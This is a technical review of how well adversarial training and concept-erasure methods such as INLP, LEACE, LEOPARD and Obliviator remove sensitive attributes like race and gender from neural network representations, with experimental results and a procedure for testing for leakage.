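Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor while allowing plainly unfair decisions. An employer could satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. This might happen by accident if the employer had little data on the second group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an organisation deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. An invariant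 representation (one with the same distribution in every group) makes deliberate targeting harder, but it can still describe one group's qualifications less accurately.

In medicine, group differences are often real and relevant. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of breast cancer, which is much more common in women. A classifier that predicted breast cancer equally often in men and women would be wrong, and the predictions of one with the correct rates necessarily carry some information about sex.

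Matching the groups separately for each label avoids this problem but can hide differences in severity. Suppose most sick patients in one group have mild disease and most in another have severe disease. The encoder can make their representations match only by giving some mild cases in the first group the same representation as severe cases in the second. Because of this encoding, those patients get the same predicted risk despite the difference in severity, and equally sick patients may get different predictions.

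Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariant representations are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for fairness in medical imaging. A model may encode sex without using it to discriminate, and developers can equalise error rates directly without making the whole distribution of predicted risks match across groups. They still see a use for invariance when a new data source has no labels, and for mild penalties on encoding an attribute more strongly than the task requires.

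### What later users can still do

A representation's guarantee applies to the population on which it was measured. Lechner and colleagues proved that any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer has a parity gap close to 1 on some population. Suppose 60% of each group has Z = 1 in the training data. If a bank branch attracts mainly people with Z = 1 from the first group and mainly people with Z = 0 from the second, a large gap reappears even though the encoder has not changed. The proof allows extreme populations, so it rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that ordinary changes in population would be so harmful. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows, more optimistically, that one representation can approximately satisfy several fairness criteria for tasks not known in advance.

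A later user may also be able to recover the attribute by combining the representation with other data. Suppose the representation Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups, and a second feature equals Z in the first group and 1 − Z in the second. Neither reveals the group alone, but a user who has both can identify it by checking whether they match. Lechner and colleagues proved a similar result for equalized odds, showing that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair while their combination is as unfair as possible.

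Removing information about a person's group can even hinder a user who wants to be fair. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalized odds by adjusting a trained classifier's decisions, for example by using a different cut-off score for each group. This requires knowing each person's group when making the decision, which is the information the encoder was trained to remove.

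## Does the attribute really disappear?

Adversarial training usually removes an attribute only in part. It often makes the attribute harder to predict from a representation, but a probe can often still predict it better than guessing, even when the adversary could not. The remaining leakage depends on the data, the probe, and which of the network's internal vectors the probe takes as input.

### An adversary at chance, a probe above it

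The best-known evidence comes from Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets. Their race data came from 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users, with each user's race estimated from location and wording. Their gender and age data came from up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Each experiment used about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing.

One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and user names beforehand. They also balanced the data so that guessing the attribute would be right 50% of the time and knowing it would not help with the task.

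The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. The adversary was a small network with one hidden layer, attached through gradient reversal. Its accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a probe of exactly the same design on the same tweets:

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary |
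|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

On the emoji task, the adversary cut the leakage about race by more than half, from 14.5 points above guessing to 6.0. On the mention task, it removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points for gender. The adversary's own accuracy was close to 50% in both cases, so that accuracy did not reveal the difference.

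Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested probes on separate parts of the encoder's training set. The probes still reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so the attributes could be recovered even from tweets the encoder was trained on, not only from new ones.

### Larger, stronger and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, varied its weight λ between 0.5 and 5, and used several adversaries at once, each starting from different random parameters. The table shows the leakage that remained, in percentage points above guessing:

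| Adversary | Race (emoji task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, best larger size | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| One, best other λ | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Five, 300 units each | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Using five adversaries left less leakage than the standard adversary on all three attributes, but no setting removed the leakage completely. The rows for adversary size and weight show the best of several attempts, so they somewhat overstate how well those changes work. The best size also differed between attributes. For age, 500 units worked best, while 5,000 units left 10.2 points of leakage, more than training without an adversary.

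Stronger adversarial pressure also made training less stable. With λ = 5, the network never learned the emoji task, and with ten adversaries it could not learn its main task either. Adding layers to the adversary, restarting it periodically and combining the successful methods did not improve the results further.

### Does the leakage carry over to new people?

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned what the probes had found in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). The original test divided tweets at random, so the same author's tweets could appear in both training and test data. If several men among the 436 users often tweeted about the same television series, for example, its name would predict "male" in this collection but perhaps nowhere else.

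Barrett and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the probes on authors who were not in the training data and on text from other sources:

| Test data | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| 100 newly collected Twitter authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
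| Another Twitter collection | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Outside the original collection, most results were close to chance, even for the encoder trained without an adversary. That encoder had apparently learned little about gender or age that holds for people in general, so the adversary had little to remove. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leakage would not bias the network's decisions on new samples.

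This reply considerably weakens the gender and age results, but the warning about adversaries still holds. The adversary and the probe had the same design and received the same tweets, but only the probe detected the attribute. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the finding that adversarial training does not always remove bias. Their probes stayed significantly above chance even on tweets by new authors from the same collection.

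They also did not retest race. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg's probe predicted race with 59.7% accuracy, higher than the 56.0% in their main test. The collection included 2.8 million users, so the probe is unlikely to have succeeded by recognising individual authors. However, the race labels were partly based on wording, so the tweets were bound to contain clues. Elazar and Goldberg describe this as an extreme case.

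Whether leakage must carry over to new people to matter depends on the purpose. For privacy, a pattern that holds only within one collection can matter if the attacker has labelled examples from it. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face recognition, points out that an attacker can find someone's gender by matching their face to a labelled image of the same person. Removing the attribute therefore protects only people for whom the attacker has no labelled image.

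Leakage alone does not prove that a network's decisions are biased, because its task head may not use an attribute that a probe can read, as *Association Restoration Test* (2026) notes.

### Why the adversary misses information

One cause is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains, so an accuracy of 50% may mean only that the adversary has not yet adapted to the latest changes. A probe can be trained for as long as necessary because the encoder is frozen. This would explain how two networks of the same design could get such different results from the same tweets.

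The encoder is also trained against one particular adversary. Gradient reversal changes the encoder so that the adversary's current method of prediction fails, which can happen without removing every clue. Suppose ten slang words each reveal something about an author's race and the adversary relies on three of them. The encoder can make it fail by hiding those three, and a new probe can then use the other seven. The better results with five adversaries fit this explanation, since adversaries with different starting points may rely on different clues.

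The attribute may be especially hard to remove from the representations of rare words. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten probes to predict the race of a tweet's author, then looked at the tweets that at least nine probes got right. Words found only in these tweets tended to be rarer than words found only in tweets that half the probes got right. They suggest that rare words receive too few updates during training to lose their association with one group.

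A third cause is that the attribute is correlated with the task. In another version of the emoji experiment, Elazar and Goldberg made one racial group much more common among positive tweets and the other among negative ones, so race helped to predict the emoji. Without an adversary, the leakage was 23.5 points, compared with 14.5 in the balanced data. The standard adversary reduced it only to 10.6. Five adversaries reduced it to 8.6, but task accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 76.8% for one adversary.

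Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same pattern in biology. They trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as the dataset each sample came from. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, as it should if the attributes are hidden, but a simple linear probe later recovered considerable information about them. The researchers explain this by the adversaries' limited capacity and by correlations between the attributes and age.

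### Attributes that networks learn without being asked

Entanglement can occur even when the attribute is almost unrelated to the correct answers. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call this overlearning, meaning that a network trained for a simple task also learns to recognise things the task does not require. For example, a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces also learns features that reveal race.

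They trained networks on seven datasets, with and without an adversary, then trained a probe of the same design as the adversary on the last hidden layer. Five of the results were:

| Task | Task accuracy, without → with adversary | Attribute | Guessing | Probe, no adversary | Probe, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk from medical records | 84.3% → 80.2% | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
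| Gender from faces | 90.4% → 90.2% | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | 91.4% → 90.8% | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| Author's age from tweets | 76.2% → 58.0% | Author's identity | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% |
| Identity from faces | 77.3% → 52.0% | Whether two faces come from one photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

The adversary worked well for scenes, where it removed about 60% of the leakage and lowered task accuracy by less than one point. In the last row, it removed nearly all the leakage, but task accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. For the medical records, it lowered task accuracy without hiding age. Giving the adversary more weight did not help. On tweets, it hurt task performance with little effect on leakage, and on faces it made race easier to predict.

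Song and Shmatikov also showed that an attacker can partly undo the protection. The attacker trains a separate network to predict the attribute, then learns a transformation that makes the protected representations resemble that network's internal representations. For faces, this raised the probe's accuracy on race from 53.3% to 59.4%, not far below the 62.2% it had reached without adversarial training.

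An adversary cannot learn to detect race if all the training examples show people of one race. Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and tested them on faces of four races. Probes predicted race from these networks' representations with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as when the training data included every race.

They suggest that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks, because there may be no features that reveal a face's gender without also revealing its race. Their experiments do not prove this, since the adversary may have failed because it was badly trained, and the result for scenes shows that a large reduction is sometimes possible. Still, general-purpose encoders give the idea some support. Elazar and Goldberg probed DeepMoji, an existing network trained to predict emojis in 1.2 billion tweets. The probe predicted race with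 84.7% accuracy, slightly above the 83.9% of a network they had trained specifically for that task.

### Speaker identity in speech recognition

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, wanted to let people use online speech recognition without revealing who they are. In their design, an encoder on the user's device turns speech into a representation, which a server turns into text. They trained the encoder against an adversary that tried to identify the speaker from a list of 251. They then froze the encoder and trained the adversary further to make sure it was strong.

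They also ran a more realistic test on 29 other speakers, using a separate speaker-recognition system to detect whether recordings came from the same person. The system's equal error rate is its error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same speaker. A higher rate means better privacy, up to 50%, which is the rate for random guessing.

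| Input to the attacker | Words transcribed wrongly | Known speakers identified | Equal error rate, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sound features | – | 93.1% | 5.7% |
| Encoder trained without an adversary | 10.9% | 46.3% | 23.1% |
| Encoder trained with a weak adversary weight (0.5) | 12.5% | 6.4% | 22.0% |
| Encoder trained with a strong adversary weight (2.0) | 12.5% | 2.5% | 19.6% |

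Adversarial training worked very well on the 251 known speakers but made privacy slightly worse for new ones. An encoder can make known voices hard to tell apart without removing the features that distinguish voices in general. Srivastava and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result, including too few speakers in training and an adversary that learned to identify speakers rather than compare recordings. Ordinary speech recognition training had already removed much of the speaker information.

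### Sharing medical records

*Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues, 2019) reports more success with a different training schedule. Hospitals need software that finds names, dates and other identifying details in patient notes, but privacy law prevents them from pooling their notes to train it. Friedrich and colleagues wanted hospitals to share representations instead of text, and added random noise to these representations. They trained and tested on a collection of 1,304 documents.

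The adversary had to decide whether a representation matched a sentence, or whether two representations came from the same sentence. In the false pairs, one identifying word was swapped for one of its N nearest neighbours, the words closest to it in the network's vocabulary. A larger N requires the representation to hide larger differences.

Gradient reversal with all parts training together failed. After 20 more epochs of training on the frozen representation, the adversary distinguished true pairs from false ones with over 80% accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues then used a schedule from earlier work on images:

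1. Train the encoder and the task head together.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the adversary.
3. Alternate between one epoch of training for the task head and adversary, and one for the encoder.

In step 3, the encoder minimises the task loss plus λ × |adversary's loss − loss from guessing|. With two equally likely answers, the loss from guessing is 0.69. The usual objective would reward the encoder for raising the adversary's loss from 0.69 to 0.90, but this one adds a penalty of 0.21λ, so it doesn't encourage the encoder to go past the guessing level.

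With N up to 500, the adversary stayed at chance even after training for 50 more epochs on the frozen representation. With N = 1,000, it always did better than chance. At N = 100, privacy protection lowered the score for finding identifying details, which combines missed details with false alarms, only slightly, from 97.67% to 97.4%.

This is good evidence that the training schedule matters, but the test still used the same kind of adversary on the same two matching problems. Friedrich and colleagues did not test whether a different attacker could recover names from the representations, or whether the protection holds for notes from another hospital.

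### Hospital and ethnicity in COVID-19 screening

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, aimed to equalize error rates rather than remove the attribute from the network's representation. Their network used blood tests and vital signs to predict whether emergency patients had COVID-19. The adversary was trained to predict a patient's ethnicity from the network's prediction and the correct answer. In a separate experiment, it was trained to predict which of four English hospital groups the patient had attended.

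For ethnicity, Yang and colleagues trained on patients from Oxford and tested on 72,223 later or external patients. They measured unfairness by the standard deviation of error rates across ethnic groups, so zero would mean equalized odds:

| Hospital group | Spread in share of infected patients detected, before → after | Spread in share of uninfected patients flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
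| Oxford | 3.9 → 2.2 points | 5.7 → 5.4 points |
| Portsmouth | 4.9 → 4.8 points | 3.6 → 3.6 points |
| Birmingham | 9.9 → 9.8 points | 5.1 → 3.9 points |
| Bedfordshire | 9.6 → 9.5 points | 10.4 → 9.7 points |

Only two of these changes exceed one point. Some groups were also very small. Bedfordshire had 144 infected patients in total, and 87% of all its patients were white, so detecting one more patient in a minority group could change the result by more than the 0.1-point improvement there.

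The adversary did little harm to the predictions. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen infected patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen uninfected one, changed by at most 0.01 at each hospital group. When the attribute to be removed was the hospital, AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.902, while the spread in detection rates fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points and the spread in false alarm rates from 5.3 to 4.8.

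Yang and colleagues did not train a probe on the hidden layers, and their adversary never received those layers as input. The network may therefore still clearly encode each patient's hospital, which would matter if someone reused the representation.

### Recent tests

An attribute can seem to be gone from one part of a representation but still be recoverable from another. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital stays while trying to hide each patient's recorded race. The data had five equally common racial groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The adversary's input was the model's internal vector for the last input token, a compact summary that a hospital's software might store. They tested the probes that predict race on patients who were not in the training data.

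A linear probe predicted race from the last-token vector with 20.3% accuracy and a two-layer probe with 20.6%, both consistent with guessing. The summaries were nearly as close to human-written ones as those from ordinary fine-tuning. But software might instead store the average of the vectors for all input tokens, and a linear probe could still predict race from that average about 32% of the time. When Liu and colleagues trained against a stronger adversary that used this average, they could lower the accuracy only to 30.8%.

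The success on the last token was also modest and fragile. The linear probe reached only 23.0% accuracy after fine-tuning without an adversary, so there was little to remove. Continuing the adversarial training from step 1,200 to step 2,000 raised the two-layer probe's accuracy from 20.6% to 22.8%. Another classifier correctly identified race from the generated summaries 29.9% of the time, about as often as from summaries written by people.

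*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger reduction in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Gradient reversal with λ = 25 lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the sensitive attribute from 0.746 to 0.542, where 0.5 is guessing. The evidence that the representation stayed useful came from a different setting, λ = 0.7, where AUROC for the task label fell from 0.834 to 0.805. These figures therefore don't show that one model achieved both results. The evaluation also used only linear probes.

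New probes do not always recover more of the attribute than the one used during training. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) used concept erasure throughout training, then froze the encoder and trained a deeper probe on separate data. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the deeper probe reached 57.8%, similar to the figure measured during training.

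### How to test whether an attribute is gone

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Choose the final version of the encoder and freeze it.** Select it on validation data, as Liu and colleagues did, because leakage can return with more training. The adversary's accuracy during training does not count as a result.
2. **Probe everything that other people will be able to see.** This may include other layers, averaged vectors and the network's final output.
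3. **Train several new probes.** They should include linear and multi-layer networks of different sizes, with different random starts, and the most successful one should set the reported leakage. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a linear probe on new data reached an AUROC of at most 0.554 after linear erasure, while a multi-layer probe reached 0.863 to 0.903. Size eventually matters less. In *FairNVT* (2026), increasing an attacker from three to ten hidden layers raised its accuracy by only about 1%.
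4. **Use new data.** Test the probes on people who were not in the encoder's or the probes' training data, and then on data from another source. If attackers may have labelled examples of the same people, test that case separately.
5. **Run comparisons.** Train the same probes on an encoder that had no adversary, to see how much leakage there was to remove. If the attribute is correlated with the task label, balance the probe's data so that it cannot succeed by predicting the label. Repeat the test with randomly shuffled attributes, which should give chance accuracy.
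6. **Report task loss beside leakage.** Both figures must come from the same encoder and the same λ, with their variation over several training runs. The test set must also be large enough. With two equally common groups and 10,000 independent test examples, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so a probe accuracy of 50.5% could mean no leakage or a small amount.

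## Do linear and statistical methods remove attributes better than a trained adversary?

Linear and statistical methods remove attributes better than a trained adversary when the classifier looking for the attribute is linear. The best linear method provably stops any linear classifier trained in the usual way from finding the attribute, at least on the data used to fit the method, but nonlinear probes can still find it. Newer methods that replace the adversary with a statistical measure of dependence often reduce the accuracy of nonlinear probes to within a few points of guessing. However, these methods can also greatly reduce task accuracy, and no proof covers the networks that training actually produces.

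### Editing a fixed representation

Concept erasure usually starts from an already trained encoder. The researcher freezes it and edits its representations, so the encoder no longer changes while a classifier is being trained on them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, add that adversarial training needs a main task. That makes it awkward to use on ready-made word embeddings.

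Earlier researchers had edited word embeddings by removing a direction they chose by hand, such as the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". Ravfogel and colleagues instead learned the directions from data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the attribute.
2. Replace every representation x with x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) × w, which removes the part of x that the classifier used.
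3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

For example, if w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), then w·x is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25. The edited representation is (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6), which gives a classifier score of zero. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each reveal part of the attribute.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, using words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before INLP was applied. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

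### What a probe removes by mistake

INLP assumes that the classifier's weights capture only the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, built a setting as favorable as possible to this assumption, but the trained classifier still gave weight to other features. Removing the classifier's direction then damages those features too.

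Suppose a representation consists of two unrelated numbers, each +1 or −1. The first records gender and the second records something the task needs. Deleting the first number would remove gender without harming the task. But if chance patterns in the training data give the probe weights of (2, 1), INLP removes that direction instead. Every point then lies on a single line, where the men's average still differs from the women's. The next round removes that line too, leaving no information about gender or the task.

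Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the damage builds more slowly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shrinks the representation, eventually to zero if the rounds continue. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender in word embeddings from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words. INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

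### R-LACE: the min-max game with a linear adversary

R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), keeps the attribute game but makes both players much simpler. The encoder's role goes to a projection P, which deletes a fixed number of dimensions, and the adversary is a linear classifier with weights θ. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the game as:

min over θ of max over P of the sum of loss(y, θ·Px)

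R-LACE alternates between several gradient steps that improve the classifier's prediction of the attribute and several that change the projection P to make that prediction worse. An average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes P hard to adjust gradually. R-LACE therefore allows such averages during training and converts the result to a true projection at the end.

R-LACE trains its projection P against a classifier that keeps adapting, so P can target the directions that encode the attribute, whereas INLP deletes whatever directions each successive classifier used. But R-LACE still has to search for P by gradient steps.

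### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that no search is necessary. They proved that no linear classifier can have a lower average loss than one that gives everyone the same answer if and only if every group has the same average representation. This holds for every convex loss, meaning one whose graph never curves downwards, such as cross-entropy.

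The proof relies on the loss being convex, which means that spreading scores around their average never lowers the average loss. For a correct label of +1, the logistic loss is 0.69 at a score of 0 and 0.13 at a score of 2, an average of 0.41. At a score of 1 it is 0.31. Replacing every score in a group with the group's average score therefore never raises the average loss. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score at the group's average point, so if the groups share that point, this replacement gives everyone the same score, and a constant answer does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

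LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance. For two groups, the formula reduces to:

edited x = x − δ × [δ·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δ·Σ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the representation vary together. Each point moves along δ by an amount adjusted for those correlations.

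Suppose the second number in a representation has the same distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first number equals the second plus 1 in group A, and the second minus 1 in group B. Setting the first number to zero would remove the difference between the groups, but it would turn (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE undoes only the shift between the groups, so it turns (3, 2) into (2, 2). Over all the data, the mean squared change is 1 with LEACE and 2 with zeroing.

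Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The representations came from BERT, a Google language model that turns each text into 768 numbers. After LEACE, logistic regression predicted gender no better than guessing. R-LACE came close to this result but took about 100 times as long, and INLP did not reach it with a small edit.

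Editing representations to defeat linear probes for gender reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158. Defeating linear probes therefore did not guarantee equal error rates, even for a linear classifier.

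The smaller edit also makes it possible to erase an attribute from every layer of a language model. Belrose and colleagues did this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the layers after it. This raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random directions had no effect, so the model does rely on parts of speech. An earlier linear method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on them.

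### Why a nonlinear probe still succeeds

Equal averages do not make two groups alike. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each representation has two numbers:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | −1 or +1, equally often |
| Group B | −1 | −3 or +3, equally often |

The two groups' averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only in the first number. The two numbers are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets the first to zero for everyone and leaves the second alone. Both groups now have an average of (0, 0), and logistic regression learns a weight of zero.

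A probe that squares the second number gets 1 for everyone in group A and 9 for everyone in group B, so it identifies the group every time. Even a hand-picked linear rule that assigns people to group B if their second number is above 2 is right for 75% of people, which is better than guessing. The theorem allows this because it concerns average loss rather than the accuracy of a particular cut-off.

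The 85% accuracy on GloVe after INLP shows the same weakness in real data.

### Measuring dependence without an adversary

One response is to compute many nonlinear features of the representation and apply linear erasure to them. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* does this using R-LACE's minimax game. Belrose and colleagues note that protection built for one set of features does not transfer well to another.

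The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures nonlinear dependence directly. LEACE makes the covariance between the attribute and each number in the representation zero, while HSIC adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. In the example, the second number doesn't covary with the group, but its square does, so HSIC detects the dependence.

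Researchers estimate HSIC from similarities between pairs of examples:

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K holds the similarity between the representations of every two of the n examples, and L holds the similarity between their attributes. H subtracts the averages. The result is large when examples with similar representations also tend to share the attribute. With a suitable similarity measure, such as the Gaussian exp(−distance² / 2σ²), HSIC is zero over the whole population only if the representation and the attribute are independent. HSIC doesn't require training a second network, so it cannot become outdated as the encoder changes, as an adversary can. But on a finite sample, it may miss dependence that is weak or hard to detect with the chosen σ.

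### LEOPARD and Obliviator

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), matches the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. It looks for a projection that minimises a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. The square of this distance is the average similarity within group A, plus that within group B, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. For the second number in the example, with σ = 1, this is 0.57 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.93. It would be zero if the distributions matched.

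LEOPARD can only delete directions, and in this example it would have to delete both directions because the two groups differ along every one. The user balances erasure against usefulness by choosing how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD worked better after a LEACE-style projection had removed the difference in averages, so Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend running the projection first.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, allow nonlinear edits and make them gradually. Each round of their method, Obliviator, has two steps:

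1. Train a small encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original representation high. If task labels are available, keep the HSIC with those high too.
2. Find functions of the output that align well with the information to keep but have no covariance with the attribute. Use their values as the input to the next round.

A single round did not fully erase the attribute, even with a deeper encoder.

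Akbari and colleagues also compared Obliviator with earlier methods, including Adversarial Scrubbing, which trains a neural adversary. They used BERT models fine-tuned for three tasks and reported the result from the most successful of ten nonlinear probes. The best earlier method on each dataset left the attribute predictable at 12 to 14 points above guessing, while Obliviator brought the probes close to guessing on all three.

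The results depended on which probe was used. In one experiment, neural network probes did no better than guessing, while a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, another nonlinear classifier, reached about 80%. The neural probes did about as well once Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been there before, but the networks had failed to learn it.

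### An autoencoder that receives the attribute

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use HSIC only to remove the attribute, and preserve everything else by a different route. An encoder e turns the original representation x into a code z. A decoder d then tries to rebuild x from z and the attribute c. Both networks minimise the same loss:

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ × HSIC(e(x), c)

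The decoder already has the attribute, so the encoder only needs to store the other information required for a good reconstruction. Training only minimises this loss, which avoids the instability of a min-max game. It also needs no task labels.

The guarantee rests on an assumption about the data. Simai and colleagues suppose that each representation X combines the attribute C with some remaining content U, that X determines both, and that U and C are independent. If the code Z is independent of C, then:

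I(X;Z) = H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C)

The left side is the information the code keeps about the original. The last term is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the code and the attribute are known. Perfect reconstruction makes this term zero, so the code keeps H(X|C), which equals H(U). No other code independent of the attribute can keep more. If a representation records one of eight equally common topics and one of two equally common genders, it holds 3 + 1 = 4 bits. The ideal code keeps the 3 bits about the topic and none about gender.

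Independence between content and attribute is a strong assumption. In Bias in Bios, some professions have many more women than others, so a code that keeps the profession must reveal something about gender. Training a decoder to reconstruct the input from the code and the attribute does not solve this. For example, if a code stored each person's height as a percentile within their own sex, a decoder that was also given the sex could recover the height, but a later user who had only the code could not.

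Simai and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial data by making the attribute depend increasingly on one of three hidden numbers. A probe's accuracy at predicting the attribute from the code stayed near chance throughout. The other two numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the one linked to the attribute gradually became harder to recover. The method thus removed information that overlapped with the attribute instead of leaving the attribute detectable.

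The guarantee also requires perfect reconstruction and exact independence, which training may not achieve. When reconstruction is imperfect and a stability condition holds, a further proof bounds how much of the rest of the content is lost, but not how much of the attribute is left.

### Leakage and task accuracy compared

Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier nonlinear methods that spread out the representations within each group. They used Bias in Bios and DIAL, a collection of tweets with race labels based on dialect. The probes were multi-layer networks from the software library scikit-learn. Guessing is right 53.5% of the time for gender and 50% for race.

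| Method | Bias in Bios: gender probe | Bias in Bios: profession | DIAL: race probe | DIAL: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD after linear erasure, strong setting | 54.1% | 54.1% | 57.2% | 70.2% |
| LEOPARD after linear erasure, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | – | – |

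LEOPARD had the better trade-off on Bias in Bios, but on DIAL it left more leakage and lowered task accuracy more. The strong setting keeps 50 dimensions for Bias in Bios and only 15 for DIAL, which suggests that information about race is spread over many directions that also carry sentiment.

Simai and colleagues used a stronger probe, a network with five hidden layers, and took the best of three attempts. On BERT representations from Bias in Bios, the probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, and profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61% with task labels and 56% without them. The advantage over Obliviator held for three other language models, although the comparison for Llama 3.2 1B was at a gender accuracy of about 63%, well above guessing.

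They then attacked their codes with other kinds of probe. The second dataset here is a version of DIAL in which the task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user:

| Probe | Bias in Bios: gender (guessing 53.7%) | Bias in Bios: profession | DIAL: race (guessing 50.1%) | DIAL: mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with four hidden layers | 55.6% | 73.3% | 52.9% | 69.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 70.7% |
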